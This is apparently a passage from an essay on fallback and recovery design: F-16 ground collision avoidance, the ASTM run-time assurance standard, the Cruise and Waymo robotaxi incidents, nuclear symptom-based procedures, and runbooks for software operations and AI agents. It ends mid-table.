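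The list can still be short. In *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, Trombetta tested versions with three and five paths on a Learjet flying against simulated terrain. Three paths were enough, as long as each included a climb. Trombetta also recommended that the software keep checking the terrain during the manoeuvre.

### Why preventing collisions comes third

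The designers put three priorities in order, and preventing collisions came last. The requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list show what this meant in practice:

| Priority | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|
| Do no harm | No recovery during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or if a supporting subsystem has failed |
| Do not interfere | No recovery during landing; the pilot can reduce the protection or turn it off |
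| Prevent collisions | Recover when the predicted path meets the terrain, including buffers |

The first priority exists because a mistaken recovery could be so dangerous. If the navigation system failed and the software had the wrong attitude for the jet, the autopilot might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The software therefore monitors its inputs and doesn't act when something it depends on has failed.

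The second priority is mainly about false triggers. Fighter pilots often fly low or dive at the ground on purpose, for example to strafe a target. In a study during Auto GCAS's development, one pilot predicted that a single unnecessary pull-up would lead pilots to turn the system off.

As an invented example, suppose a cautious version of the system prevents 99% of crashes when it is on, but pilots find it so annoying that they turn it off for 30% of their flying time. If crashes are spread evenly over that time, it prevents 69% of them overall. A version that acts later prevents only 95% when it is on, but if pilots turn it off just 2% of the time, it prevents 93% overall. Staff at the shop could likewise disable the refund agent's check if they keep finding refunds on hold for no reason.

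To find out how late the software could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive toward the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how many more seconds each pilot could have waited and still just missed the ground. From the results, the designers chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have pulled up with less time than that left, so a takeover at that point doesn't count as a nuisance.

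Taking over with only 1.5 seconds left leaves little margin for error. In that time, a jet in a 45-degree dive at 400 knots travels about 1,000 feet and loses about 700 feet of altitude. Errors in the map, the measured position and the autopilot's flying must all fit within those 700 feet. Taking over with 4 seconds left would allow for much larger errors, but would interrupt many deliberate dives. For very low flying, pilots can select a mode with smaller buffers, which interrupts them less often but gives them less protection.

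### Test results and lives saved

The system first flew on an experimental F-16. According to Skoog, by 2009 more than 40 pilots had flown over 2,500 automatic recoveries in 22 years of work, and the system had saved the test aircraft in 1995.

For the version meant for the fleet, the test team simulated every run before flying it. The first runs over smooth terrain left at least 4 seconds of reaction time. The team then reduced this to 3, 2 and then 1.5 seconds, stopping as soon as the crew became uncomfortable. The plan covered speeds from 200 knots to the jet's maximum and dives up to vertical, with the aircraft upright or inverted.

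This phase ended in 2010 with the 103rd flight, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010). Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the total at 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, while Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports more than 2,000.

The Air Force fielded Auto GCAS on later-model F-16s in autumn 2014, although Thuloweit dates the first installations to 2013. The F-35 followed in 2019. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Any such count depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the system, but the software acts so late that few of those pilots would probably have had time to save themselves.

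AFRL also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes, but only 26% of aircraft losses. If all three figures are right, the system could prevent about 74% of the deaths and 25% of the losses. The remaining losses involve roughly an eighth as many deaths per aircraft as these crashes.

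### Crashes it does not prevent

Auto GCAS is designed only to keep the jet from hitting the ground, so it can't prevent a collision with another aircraft. It also can't keep a jet climbing after the engine has failed. Its requirements deliberately exclude automatic recovery when the jet is landing, flying too slowly or pitched up too steeply, because the manoeuvre could then get in the pilot's way or make things worse.

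Other gaps come from the data. The system relies on GPS and a stored map and has no sensor of its own to detect the ground, so it can't avoid a new tower that isn't on the map.

Many aircraft also went without the system. Older F-16s need new hardware to run it because their flight-control computers are analog, and the Air Force chose not to start with the F-15 because computers don't control that aircraft in the same way. Thuloweit reports that an F-16 without the system flew into the ground in 2001, killing its pilot, Aaron George, and a photographer, Judson Brohmer. The commander of George's former squadron said that Auto GCAS could have saved them.

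To prevent mid-air collisions, engineers built a second system that chooses among nine manoeuvres. The two systems can conflict, since diving away from another jet may mean hitting the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes a combined version that rules out any manoeuvre that would avoid the other aircraft but hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues consider this better than running the two separately, but say that integration greatly increases cost and development time. The alternative is to keep the systems separate and respond to the most urgent danger first. A drone might then climb to miss a hill and cross into forbidden airspace, which may or may not be acceptable.

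### Certifying a fallback

Civil aviation requires failures of safety-critical parts to be "extremely improbable", which means they happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for some 114,000 years to log that many hours, so nobody can show that a neural network meets this standard by flying it and waiting for failures.

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269), published in 2021 by the international standards organization ASTM, describes another approach, called run-time assurance. As in Simplex, developers certify only the parts that keep the complex component within safe limits. A safety monitor acts as both trigger and selector, and each "recovery function" is an entry in the fallback library. Although ASTM wrote the standard for drones, one of its examples is ground collision avoidance with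 a human pilot as the unverified component, since even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or pass out.

*ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues who helped draft the standard, explains that the monitor, switch and recovery functions must reach the level of assurance that the complex component would otherwise have needed. This is still easier than assuring the complex component itself if the fallback is much simpler.

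ASTM also requires designers to work out where the fallback is available. If *D*ᵣ is the set of conditions in which at least one recovery function works, and *D*ₘ the set in which at least one monitor can detect trouble, the system may operate only in

*D* = *D*ᵣ ∩ *D*ₘ

If a drone's recovery functions work between 40 and 120 knots and its monitors work between 60 and 150, the drone may fly only between 60 and 120 knots. To let it fly faster, its designers would need a recovery function that works at higher speeds. The equivalent rule for the shop would forbid its agent any task for which no fallback on the list would work.

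The formula alone isn't quite enough, because a monitor could detect trouble and then select a recovery function that doesn't work under the current conditions. Nagarajan and colleagues specify that the monitor must trigger a suitable one. When several are available, ASTM requires a priority scheme and suggests choosing the function with the lowest-risk outcome. Each function must also be ready to run when selected. ASTM recommends, but does not require, that the false alarm rate be acceptable, and the designer sets the number.

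Someone still has to verify the monitor and the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues describe verifying one component at a time, with each guarantee depending on stated assumptions about the other components. A proof that the jet will clear the ground might depend on the map being accurate to within a certain number of feet, which the map's supplier must then show. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a fallback adds cost, parts that can fail and ways for an attacker to get in, so designers shouldn't add one where a simple controller could do the whole job.

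Once the fallback is approved, developers can upgrade the complex component with little recertification, much as engineers did with the original Simplex. But meeting the ASTM standard doesn't guarantee approval. When ASTM drafted it, regulators had no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such components.

AI pilots are an obvious candidate for this approach. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI* (2026) covers Lockheed Martin's February 2026 announcement that an AI agent had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the X-62A, a modified F-16, with people on board. The announcement isn't evidence that Auto GCAS was protecting the flight. The system's prediction would work the same way whoever was flying, but its 1.5-second limit is based on when human pilots become uncomfortable and want to pull up. An AI pilot has no such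 discomfort and needn't have access to the off switch. Engineers could therefore let the autopilot take over earlier, with a wider margin for error, though this would leave less room to manoeuvre near the ground.

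## Minimal risk manoeuvres in self-driving cars

A minimal risk manoeuvre is what a self-driving car does when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip, such as pulling over or stopping in its lane. The manoeuvre should end in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Auto GCAS on the F-16 has only one recovery, but a car has several manoeuvres, and the safest one depends on the road, the fault and who is nearby.

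The term "minimal risk condition" comes from J3016, the engineering society SAE's vocabulary for automated driving. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) points out that the car must be stopped and stable but that, despite the name, nobody has to show that the remaining risk is as low as it could be. SAE also doesn't present J3016 as a safety standard.

UN Regulation 157 requires such a manoeuvre for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car but may ask the human driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must be able to stop the car. The regulation at first limited these systems to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a record of its amendments, shows that since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, with added rules on lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres. Stopping in lane is a worse option at higher speeds. Braking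 at 4 m/s², a car needs 35 m to stop from 60 km/h but 163 m from 130 km/h, and it then stands in the path of motorway traffic. Stopping on the hard shoulder is safer if the car can still reach it.

### The usual entries

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so its fallback library has to cover more situations. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, sorted faults into five "degraded states", each with its own response. The engineering consultancy Exponent lists them in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

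| State | What is wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Works until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if needed, then returns to the depot |
| 3 | A fault that puts normal driving at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually while steering away from places such as intersections |
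| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The more capabilities a self-driving car has lost, the simpler the manoeuvre it attempts. Stopping in its lane requires little more than working brakes, but leaves the car in traffic. Pulling over gets the car out of the way, but requires working steering and an accurate picture of what is around and underneath it.

The car can also ask a remote human for help, which requires a data connection and somebody free to answer.

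According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a separate program chose the car's response after a collision based on who or what else was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the collision seemed. In many cases the program made the car pull over, and in others it kept the car where it was.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the street ahead of them against the signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane when oncoming traffic made her stop in the Nissan's. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her into the path of the Cruise car, and fled.

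Koopman combined the timelines in the two reports, measuring from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
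| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a degraded state |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

Whether the car could have avoided hitting her is disputed. Exponent estimates that a human driver needs 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and just over a second to brake, so even a driver who saw the Nissan hit her would probably have been too late. Koopman holds the car to a higher standard because it had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and a computer can react faster than a person. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have been enough to avoid hitting her.

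The fallback began after that first stop and depended on the software's estimate of where the woman was. The software located impacts using the objects it had been tracking just before contact. The woman was so low and so close that the car's lidar, which measures distance with lasers, could detect only one raised leg, bent toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software classed a side collision as less severe, which triggered a pullover into the outermost lane.

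The car was already in the outermost lane, so the pullover should have counted as complete. But the car's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software searched for another place to stop. With a correct map, the pullover would apparently have required no further driving. The software would have chosen the emergency stop instead of a pullover if it had located the woman correctly.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car carried out the wrong approved manoeuvre because it had misjudged the situation, even though the right one was also on its list. It also failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, but this didn't affect its choice, because the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. The shop's refund agent could fail in the same way if it wrongly recorded that no money had moved.

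A different fallback, meant for mechanical and electronic faults, ended the dragging. Her body held back one of the rear wheels, and the software responded to the mismatch in wheel speeds by stopping the car, still without detecting that anyone was there. Otherwise the car might have kept driving for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over. This second trigger worked because it didn't rely on the misleading tracking data that the first one had used.

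Cruise commissioned both reports and blacked out much of Exponent's, including most of the section on how the software chose a response. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, criticises these redactions and notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light, but they are still damaging. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the next day, and that nobody pointed it out in the first meetings. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

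### The recall

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems. The update kept both manoeuvres available but changed how the software chose between them. The recall report doesn't give the new selection rule, but it states that on 2 October the updated software would have kept the car where it was.

Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles before the crash. At that rate, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was between 5% and 39%, so Cruise could easily have driven that far without discovering the flaw. Developers therefore need to test a selector with false or missing inputs, since ordinary driving may take years to produce them.

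### Should the car have waited?

Koopman calls the minimal risk condition "at best, a relative statement" and considers the strategy inadequate in complex situations. He argues that a car shouldn't move after a collision until every vulnerable person has been located, including anyone underneath it, and that a short wait for remote staff is worth the disruption to traffic.

The Cruise car paused for a twentieth of a second. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was moving again. According to notes from Cruise's interviews, one staff member saw the woman thrown onto the hood and could hear the bumps. If the car had waited ten seconds, someone could have told it to stay put.

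Waiting is also risky, since a stationary car can cause a second crash. Suppose that waiting in the lane for 30 seconds carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash as bad as dragging someone. Moving immediately is then the worse choice if the chance that somebody is under the car is above 1 in 10,000. That chance is surely much higher after the car has hit something that its own software treats as a possible person. On a motorway, though, the risk of a second crash might be a hundred times greater, and pulling over could be right after a light scrape with another car. Koopman's rule is most convincing on city streets like this one, where the speed limit was 25 mph.

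A human may also choose badly. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise classified it as a minor collision, based on what the remote staff had reported. Those staff might have approved the pullover if the car had sent them a request.

The crash shows that reaching an approved end state isn't enough if the car can hurt someone on the way there. It isn't evidence against minimal risk manoeuvres, because an emergency stop is one of them and would have prevented the dragging. Koopman suspects that Cruise's designers made the car so quick to move because the company had faced heavy criticism for cars that stalled and blocked traffic.

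### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had hundreds of robotaxis in the area. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, halting and then taking their turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they sometimes also ask a remote assistant to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

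According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, the first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level and answers slowed. The cars were designed to wait for an answer, so some stood at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

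Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) misreports the number of stops as the number of cars. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Waymo also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, so the fallback usually worked.

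Asking remote staff for confirmation failed as a fallback because so many cars needed the same people at once. As a hypothetical example, suppose 800 cars share a remote team that can answer 100 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car asks once an hour, or about 13 requests a minute in total, and no car waits long. During a blackout, each car reaches a traffic light without power after every two minutes of driving and asks for confirmation. If the team could keep up, it would get 400 requests a minute. Since it can answer only 100, each car gets an answer once every eight minutes. The car drives for two of those minutes and waits for the other six, so at any moment 600 cars are standing still.

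If *N* cars each drive for *Z* minutes between requests and the team answers *X* requests a minute, the average wait settles at about *N*/*X* − *Z* minutes. When this formula gives zero or less, the team can keep up.

| Situation | Average wait | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 800 cars, 100 answers a minute | 6 minutes | 600 |
| Twice the staff | 2 minutes | 400 |
| Cars ask at one dark light in five | Very short | Few |
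| Twice the cars, original staff | 14 minutes | 1,400 |

Doubling the staff still leaves half the fleet stopped, whereas reducing how often cars send requests to remote staff nearly eliminates the queue. The real situation was worse because a waiting car also delays the traffic behind it. Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, observed that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which is hard to resolve if remote staff deal with each car separately.

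Tests on one car at a time wouldn't reveal this problem, because the car would stop, ask, get an answer and drive on. The shop would face a similar queue if its payment service failed on a busy afternoon and its agent handed 500 refunds to the same clerk.

### What the stopped cars blocked

A stationary car may be safe for its passengers and still endanger people elsewhere. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo blocked its way. Firefighters at a burning substation had to move another Waymo to make room for more crews, and a third blocked a unit on its way to a different fire.

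Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. There had been a warning six months earlier, during a smaller emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers called five times without getting an effective response and the mayor had to text the company.

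SFMTA acknowledges it can't cleanly separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut. It counted 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes staff were too busy to record many others.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That is a fair description of the staffing and the late suspension of service, but the software also made the cars wait indefinitely for an answer. A time limit would have given them a second fallback. For example, after a minute without an answer, a car could have pulled over if the way was clear, or at least stopped short of the intersection.

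### What Waymo and regulators changed

Waymo's main change reduces the number of requests that cars send to remote assistants. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, and cars there receive this information directly. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that these cars no longer need to ask remote assistants about dark traffic lights during a blackout. Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in these requests so staff can respond sooner. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives said that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but they didn't say how many people it had added.

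The blackout setting removes a human check when the streets are most confusing. The thousands of successful crossings in December suggest this is a reasonable trade, though Waymo hasn't published how many of them involved a remote assistant. The setting also applies only to power cuts. After an earthquake, hundreds of cars might request help at once with cracked roads, debris or people directing traffic by hand, and no single piece of information would resolve all those requests. Koopman told Insurance Journal that regulators should demand proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake.

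KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43 cars. A Waymo manager told the hearing that the company could add operators as demand rose. But a blackout can increase demand faster than extra operators can start work, so a large fleet needs either spare staff or cars that can manage without remote help.

On 1 March 2026, the day before the hearing, a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. A California law, AB 1777, gave operators until 1 July 2026 to provide a line on which emergency crews can reach a human within 30 seconds. This addresses the 53-minute call, but it doesn't require anyone to respond faster to requests from the cars.

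The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) has asked the state for broader rules. It wants operators to write emergency plans with the city, test them in exercises and disclose where and for how long their cars stop. It also wants the requirements to grow with fleet size, because a remote team large enough for 800 cars may be far too small for 1,600.

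## Runbooks in nuclear plants and computer operations

A runbook is a step-by-step procedure for a known kind of operational failure. A power station or a large website may have hundreds, so staff have to work out which one applies while the failure is still unfolding. If they misjudge the situation, they may follow the wrong one, much as the Cruise car carried out the wrong manoeuvre. Operators made this mistake at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, and the nuclear industry responded by changing how operators choose a procedure.

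### From events to symptoms

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then failed to close. Water escaping through the valve made the level rise in one part of the system, and the operators concluded that the system held too much water. They cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted. According to samsinn-wikis' *Operating experience*, the operators' procedures treated a high level as the sign of a different type of accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that mechanical faults started the accident and human errors made it much worse.

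Procedures at the time were event-based, meaning each covered a particular accident, such as a broken steam pipe. Lochbaum, a former instructor at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* (2016) that operators therefore had to diagnose the cause before they could choose a procedure. Lochbaum adds that even the right procedure gave little help if the equipment it called for was broken.

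Symptom-based procedures start from what operators can measure. In the version for Westinghouse reactors, operators keep checking six safety functions, in this order:

1. The nuclear chain reaction has stopped.
2. Water is cooling the core.
3. The heat has somewhere to go.
4. The reactor vessel is not under dangerous stress.
5. The containment building is sound.
6. The cooling system holds the right amount of water.

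If readings show that one of these is in danger, operators work to restore it, whatever the cause. At Three Mile Island, the temperature and pressure readings showed that water in the reactor could boil, which was reason enough to keep the emergency water running, even for someone who knew nothing about the valve.

A plant with 20 possible kinds of fault would need 20 event-based procedures to cover them one at a time, 190 more to cover every pair and 1,140 more to cover every group of three. It would still have none for a fault that nobody thought of. Six procedures for restoring safety functions can apply to all of these cases. Westinghouse plants also kept event-based procedures, since they can be more direct once operators are sure of the cause.

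Lochbaum notes that the newer procedures also have operators recheck the main readings in a loop, so they can use a pump that was broken an hour ago but now works. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, describes the goal as a lasting safe state until experts can step in, so the procedure ends with a handover to them.

Symptom-based procedures still need working gauges and at least one way to restore each function. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded backup generators and batteries. Workers had symptom-based procedures and guidelines for severe accidents, but they couldn't keep three of the reactor cores from melting.

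Under a symptom-based entry, the shop's agent would put a refund on hold until someone knows where the money is. The entry would cover a timeout, a crashed database and many faults the shop never anticipated.

### What a computer runbook contains

Mao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *StepFly*, studied 92 runbooks at Microsoft, most of which had 5 to 15 steps. One of them, for a drop in the availability of an online service, works roughly like this:

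| Check | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the most common error in the logs a known issue? | Stop | Continue |
| Does the error come from a recently changed file? | Roll back the change | Continue |
| Did a service that this one relies on fail at the same time? | Transfer the case to that service's team | Call an engineer |

Only one of the four endings, the rollback, repairs anything. Two others are handovers, so reaching the end of a runbook doesn't mean the problem is solved. The checks can also take more work than they seem to. To find the most common error, an engineer has to copy 11 values from the incident report into a 51-line database query.

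The best-known estimate of how much runbooks help comes from Google's book on site reliability engineering, the company's name for keeping large computer systems running. *The anatomy of a great playbook entry* quotes the book's claim that recording best practices in advance brings "roughly a 3x improvement in MTTR" (mean time to repair). Ilmo's *My notes on the SRE book* records that the comparison was with improvisation. If a service fails once a month and takes three hours to repair, a threefold improvement would cut its downtime from 36 hours a year to 12.

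The figure is based on Google's own experience, and the book doesn't give the data behind it. Engineers also tend to write runbooks for failures they have seen before, which would probably be quicker to repair even without a runbook, so some of the threefold difference may come from the type of failure rather than the runbook.

### Automated runbooks and standard changes

If the steps of a repair never change, a program can carry them out. Bernstein's *Runbook Templates* describes a simple system of this kind. Bernstein is software that coordinates coding agents. When an agent fails, a program compares the error message with a list of text patterns and takes the first rule that matches. These are four of its ten default rules:

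| Error | Action | Needs confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Code fails a style check | Run the checker's automatic fixes | No |
| A software module is missing | Install the module named in the error | Yes |
| Another program is using a network port | Kill that program | Yes |
| A service is receiving too many requests | Wait and retry | Yes |

The style fix is the only one of the ten that runs without confirmation. IT departments would call it a standard change, meaning a low-risk, well-understood change that managers have approved in advance. The approval covers one procedure under stated conditions, much like an entry in a fallback library. The shop's offer of store credit under $100 would also qualify as a standard change.

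The other rules show why a team might withhold approval. Killing the program on a port could destroy another agent's work. Installing a missing module is risky if the agent misspelled its name, because attackers publish malicious modules under likely misspellings.

A matcher like this is fast and predictable, and engineers can test it on old error messages. But it doesn't take the meaning of a message into account. Bernstein's rule for too many requests looks for "429", the standard web code for that problem. A message reporting an error on line 429 of a program would also match, unless an earlier rule caught it first, and the suggested remedy would be to wait and try again.

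### Upkeep and drills

A runbook can be correct when someone writes it and wrong by the time anyone needs it. After the Fukushima accident, NRC inspectors surveyed the severe-accident guidelines at every operating US nuclear plant. Lochbaum reports the results:

| Practice | Share of plants |
|---|---|
| Had guidelines | 100% |
| Trained workers to use them | 92% |
| Retrained workers periodically | 77% |
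| Updated the guidelines after changes to the plant | 75% |
| Had used them in emergency exercises | 60% |
| Had administrative controls to keep them up to date | 47% |

Under the guidelines at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, operators were to prevent an explosion by turning on devices that remove hydrogen. The owner had stopped testing and maintaining those devices and planned to take them out.

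As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that changes elsewhere in a system break each runbook once every two years on average. If staff drill every runbook twice a year and fix whatever they find, about 12% are broken at any given time. After three years without drills, about 78% are. A library that would cover 66.5% of failures if every runbook worked would actually cover about 59% with drills and 15% after three years without them. Everyday use exposes faults in the common runbooks, so drills matter most for runbooks that cover rare emergencies.

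AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* applies this to companies that rely on AI agents. A break-glass runbook tells people how to do the agent's work by hand when the agent fails completely. AWS recommends that staff talk through these runbooks every quarter and carry them out in a test environment twice a year. It also recommends that each runbook state when to return to normal operation. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* warns that companies often test recovery mechanisms separately and discover how they behave together only during a real incident.

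Real incidents also reveal gaps in runbooks, but somebody has to record those gaps. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, gave this job to an agent at Amazon. Over 17 weeks and 232 incident tickets, the agent looked up the runbook and posted advice, typically within 36 seconds. In the second half of the study, it also compared its advice with what the engineers had done and proposed edits to the runbook. The engineers vetted every edit and decided which to accept.

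The study had no control group, and it doesn't show that the agent made repairs faster. Tickets from automatic alarms stayed open for an average of 4.2 days in the first half and 4.7 in the second, but other work on the same service could easily have hidden or produced a change of that size. Engineers said that the agent helped them.

### When the remedy depends on the system that failed

On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services had an outage of more than four hours. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* reports that engineers knew the fix within minutes but couldn't apply it.

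OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters of computers, managed with software called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a control plane, which administers the computers, and a data plane, which runs the services. That afternoon, engineers installed a new monitoring service that made every computer send resource-intensive requests to its control plane at the same time. The requests overwhelmed the control planes of most large clusters. Services also relied on the control plane to find one another, so they soon lost contact.

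| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:51 | Rollout of the monitoring service begins |
| 3:13 | Alerts fire |
| 3:16 | Customers start to notice; engineers identify the cause |
| 3:20 | The rollout reaches the last clusters |
| 4:36 | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 | All clusters have recovered |

The trigger and the diagnosis both worked. The usual remedy for a bad rollout is to reverse it, and OpenAI had tools for this, but removing the monitoring service required access to the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond.

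The engineers therefore improvised. They simultaneously shrank some clusters, blocked network access to the control planes' administrative interface and gave the control planes more computing power. Eventually they regained enough control to remove the monitoring service. An agent whose library held only the rollback would have had to hand over to a human at 3:16. This is a real limit on what such an agent can do, though OpenAI could now vet the three workarounds and add them to a list.

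An ordinary drill might not have exposed the problem. OpenAI had tried the monitoring service on a test cluster without trouble, because the load became dangerous only on clusters above a certain size. Removing the service from that test cluster would presumably have worked too. A useful drill has to recreate the conditions of the emergency as well as the steps for fixing it. OpenAI said it would deliberately roll out bad changes to test its recovery, and build emergency access to the control plane that works under any load.

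According to AWS, the most dangerous mistake with emergency runbooks is storing them on a system that depends on the agent infrastructure, because nobody can read them when that infrastructure goes down. It recommends keeping them in a separate location, with offline copies for whoever is on call. It also suggests explicit triggers for using them, such as an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, so that staff don't lose time debating whether the situation is bad enough.

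### Language models as selectors

A language model can read a whole error message, so it would probably see that line 429 has nothing to do with too many requests. It could also recognise an overload described in unfamiliar words. But its choices are harder to test in advance than a list of patterns.

*Flow-of-Action* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches in a system that diagnoses incidents. A program scores each written procedure by how close its name is in meaning to the fault's description, and returns the best matches above a threshold. A language model then chooses what to do next. If it uses a procedure, the system turns the whole text into code and runs it from start to finish, because models that followed the steps one at a time often made mistakes.

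They tested it by injecting 90 faults of nine types into a demonstration online shop. The score below averages each version's accuracy in identifying the fault's location and its type, with a small deduction for wrong answers.

| Version | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 54.1 | 64.0 |
| Without instructions on how to use the procedures | 27.5 | Not tested |
| Without the procedures | 15.4 | Not tested |
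| Ordinary agent | 19.2 | 35.5 |

Without its procedures, the system did slightly worse than an ordinary agent, so its other parts added little by themselves. Half of its score depended on instructions for using the procedures, which suggests that just giving an agent runbooks isn't enough. These models are now very old, and stronger ones may need less guidance. The experiment measured diagnosis, not repair. The system also isn't a strict fallback library, because a model writes a new procedure when no existing one is close enough.

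Even with the right runbook, a model may not follow it. Mao and colleagues found that models skipped steps, took the wrong branch or rewrote the database queries. StepFly, their own system, works out the order of the steps before any incident and stores the queries as ready-made tools. A scheduler then decides which step can run next. With GPT-4.1, it completed about 94% of its test cases, and with a smaller model about 84%. (MENTOR, a later system, enforces a written manual more formally by computing which steps it permits next.)

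A more recent experiment directly compares prepared remedies with improvised ones. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) wrote rules for agents running on GPT-5. Each rule describes an incident and what to do about it. For example, if the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, it should delete the copy and check that no other sensitive files are exposed. Xiao and colleagues then removed the remedies, so the agent still knew what counted as an incident but had to work out its own response.

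| Agent | Success with written remedy | Success when improvising | Time with written remedy | Time when improvising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household robot | 92.3% | 81.0% | 22 s | 29 s |
| Web browser agent | 97.7% | 76.6% | 26 s | 35 s |

The written remedies made the agents more reliable and faster, though far less than three times as fast. The browser figures are imprecise because they come from fewer than 50 incidents for each version. Xiao and colleagues could see the test's risk categories when they wrote the rules, which made coverage unusually good. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, the success rates fell to 88.8% and 84.6%. Some of its remedies were impossible, such as restoring a file that no longer existed, but a human reviewer could have caught those before any agent relied on them.

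Libraries look less effective when failures are frequent and overlap. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) had ten systems each look after demonstration websites for about 90 minutes while around 60 faults occurred. One system was a fixed runbook with no language model. It mapped each type of alert to one of three actions: undo the latest change, run more copies of the service, or restart it. Systems earned a third of a point for each of three steps completed in order: linking a fault to its alerts, locating the cause, and repairing it.

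| System | Model | Score out of 100 | Faults repaired | Disruption to users (no action = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
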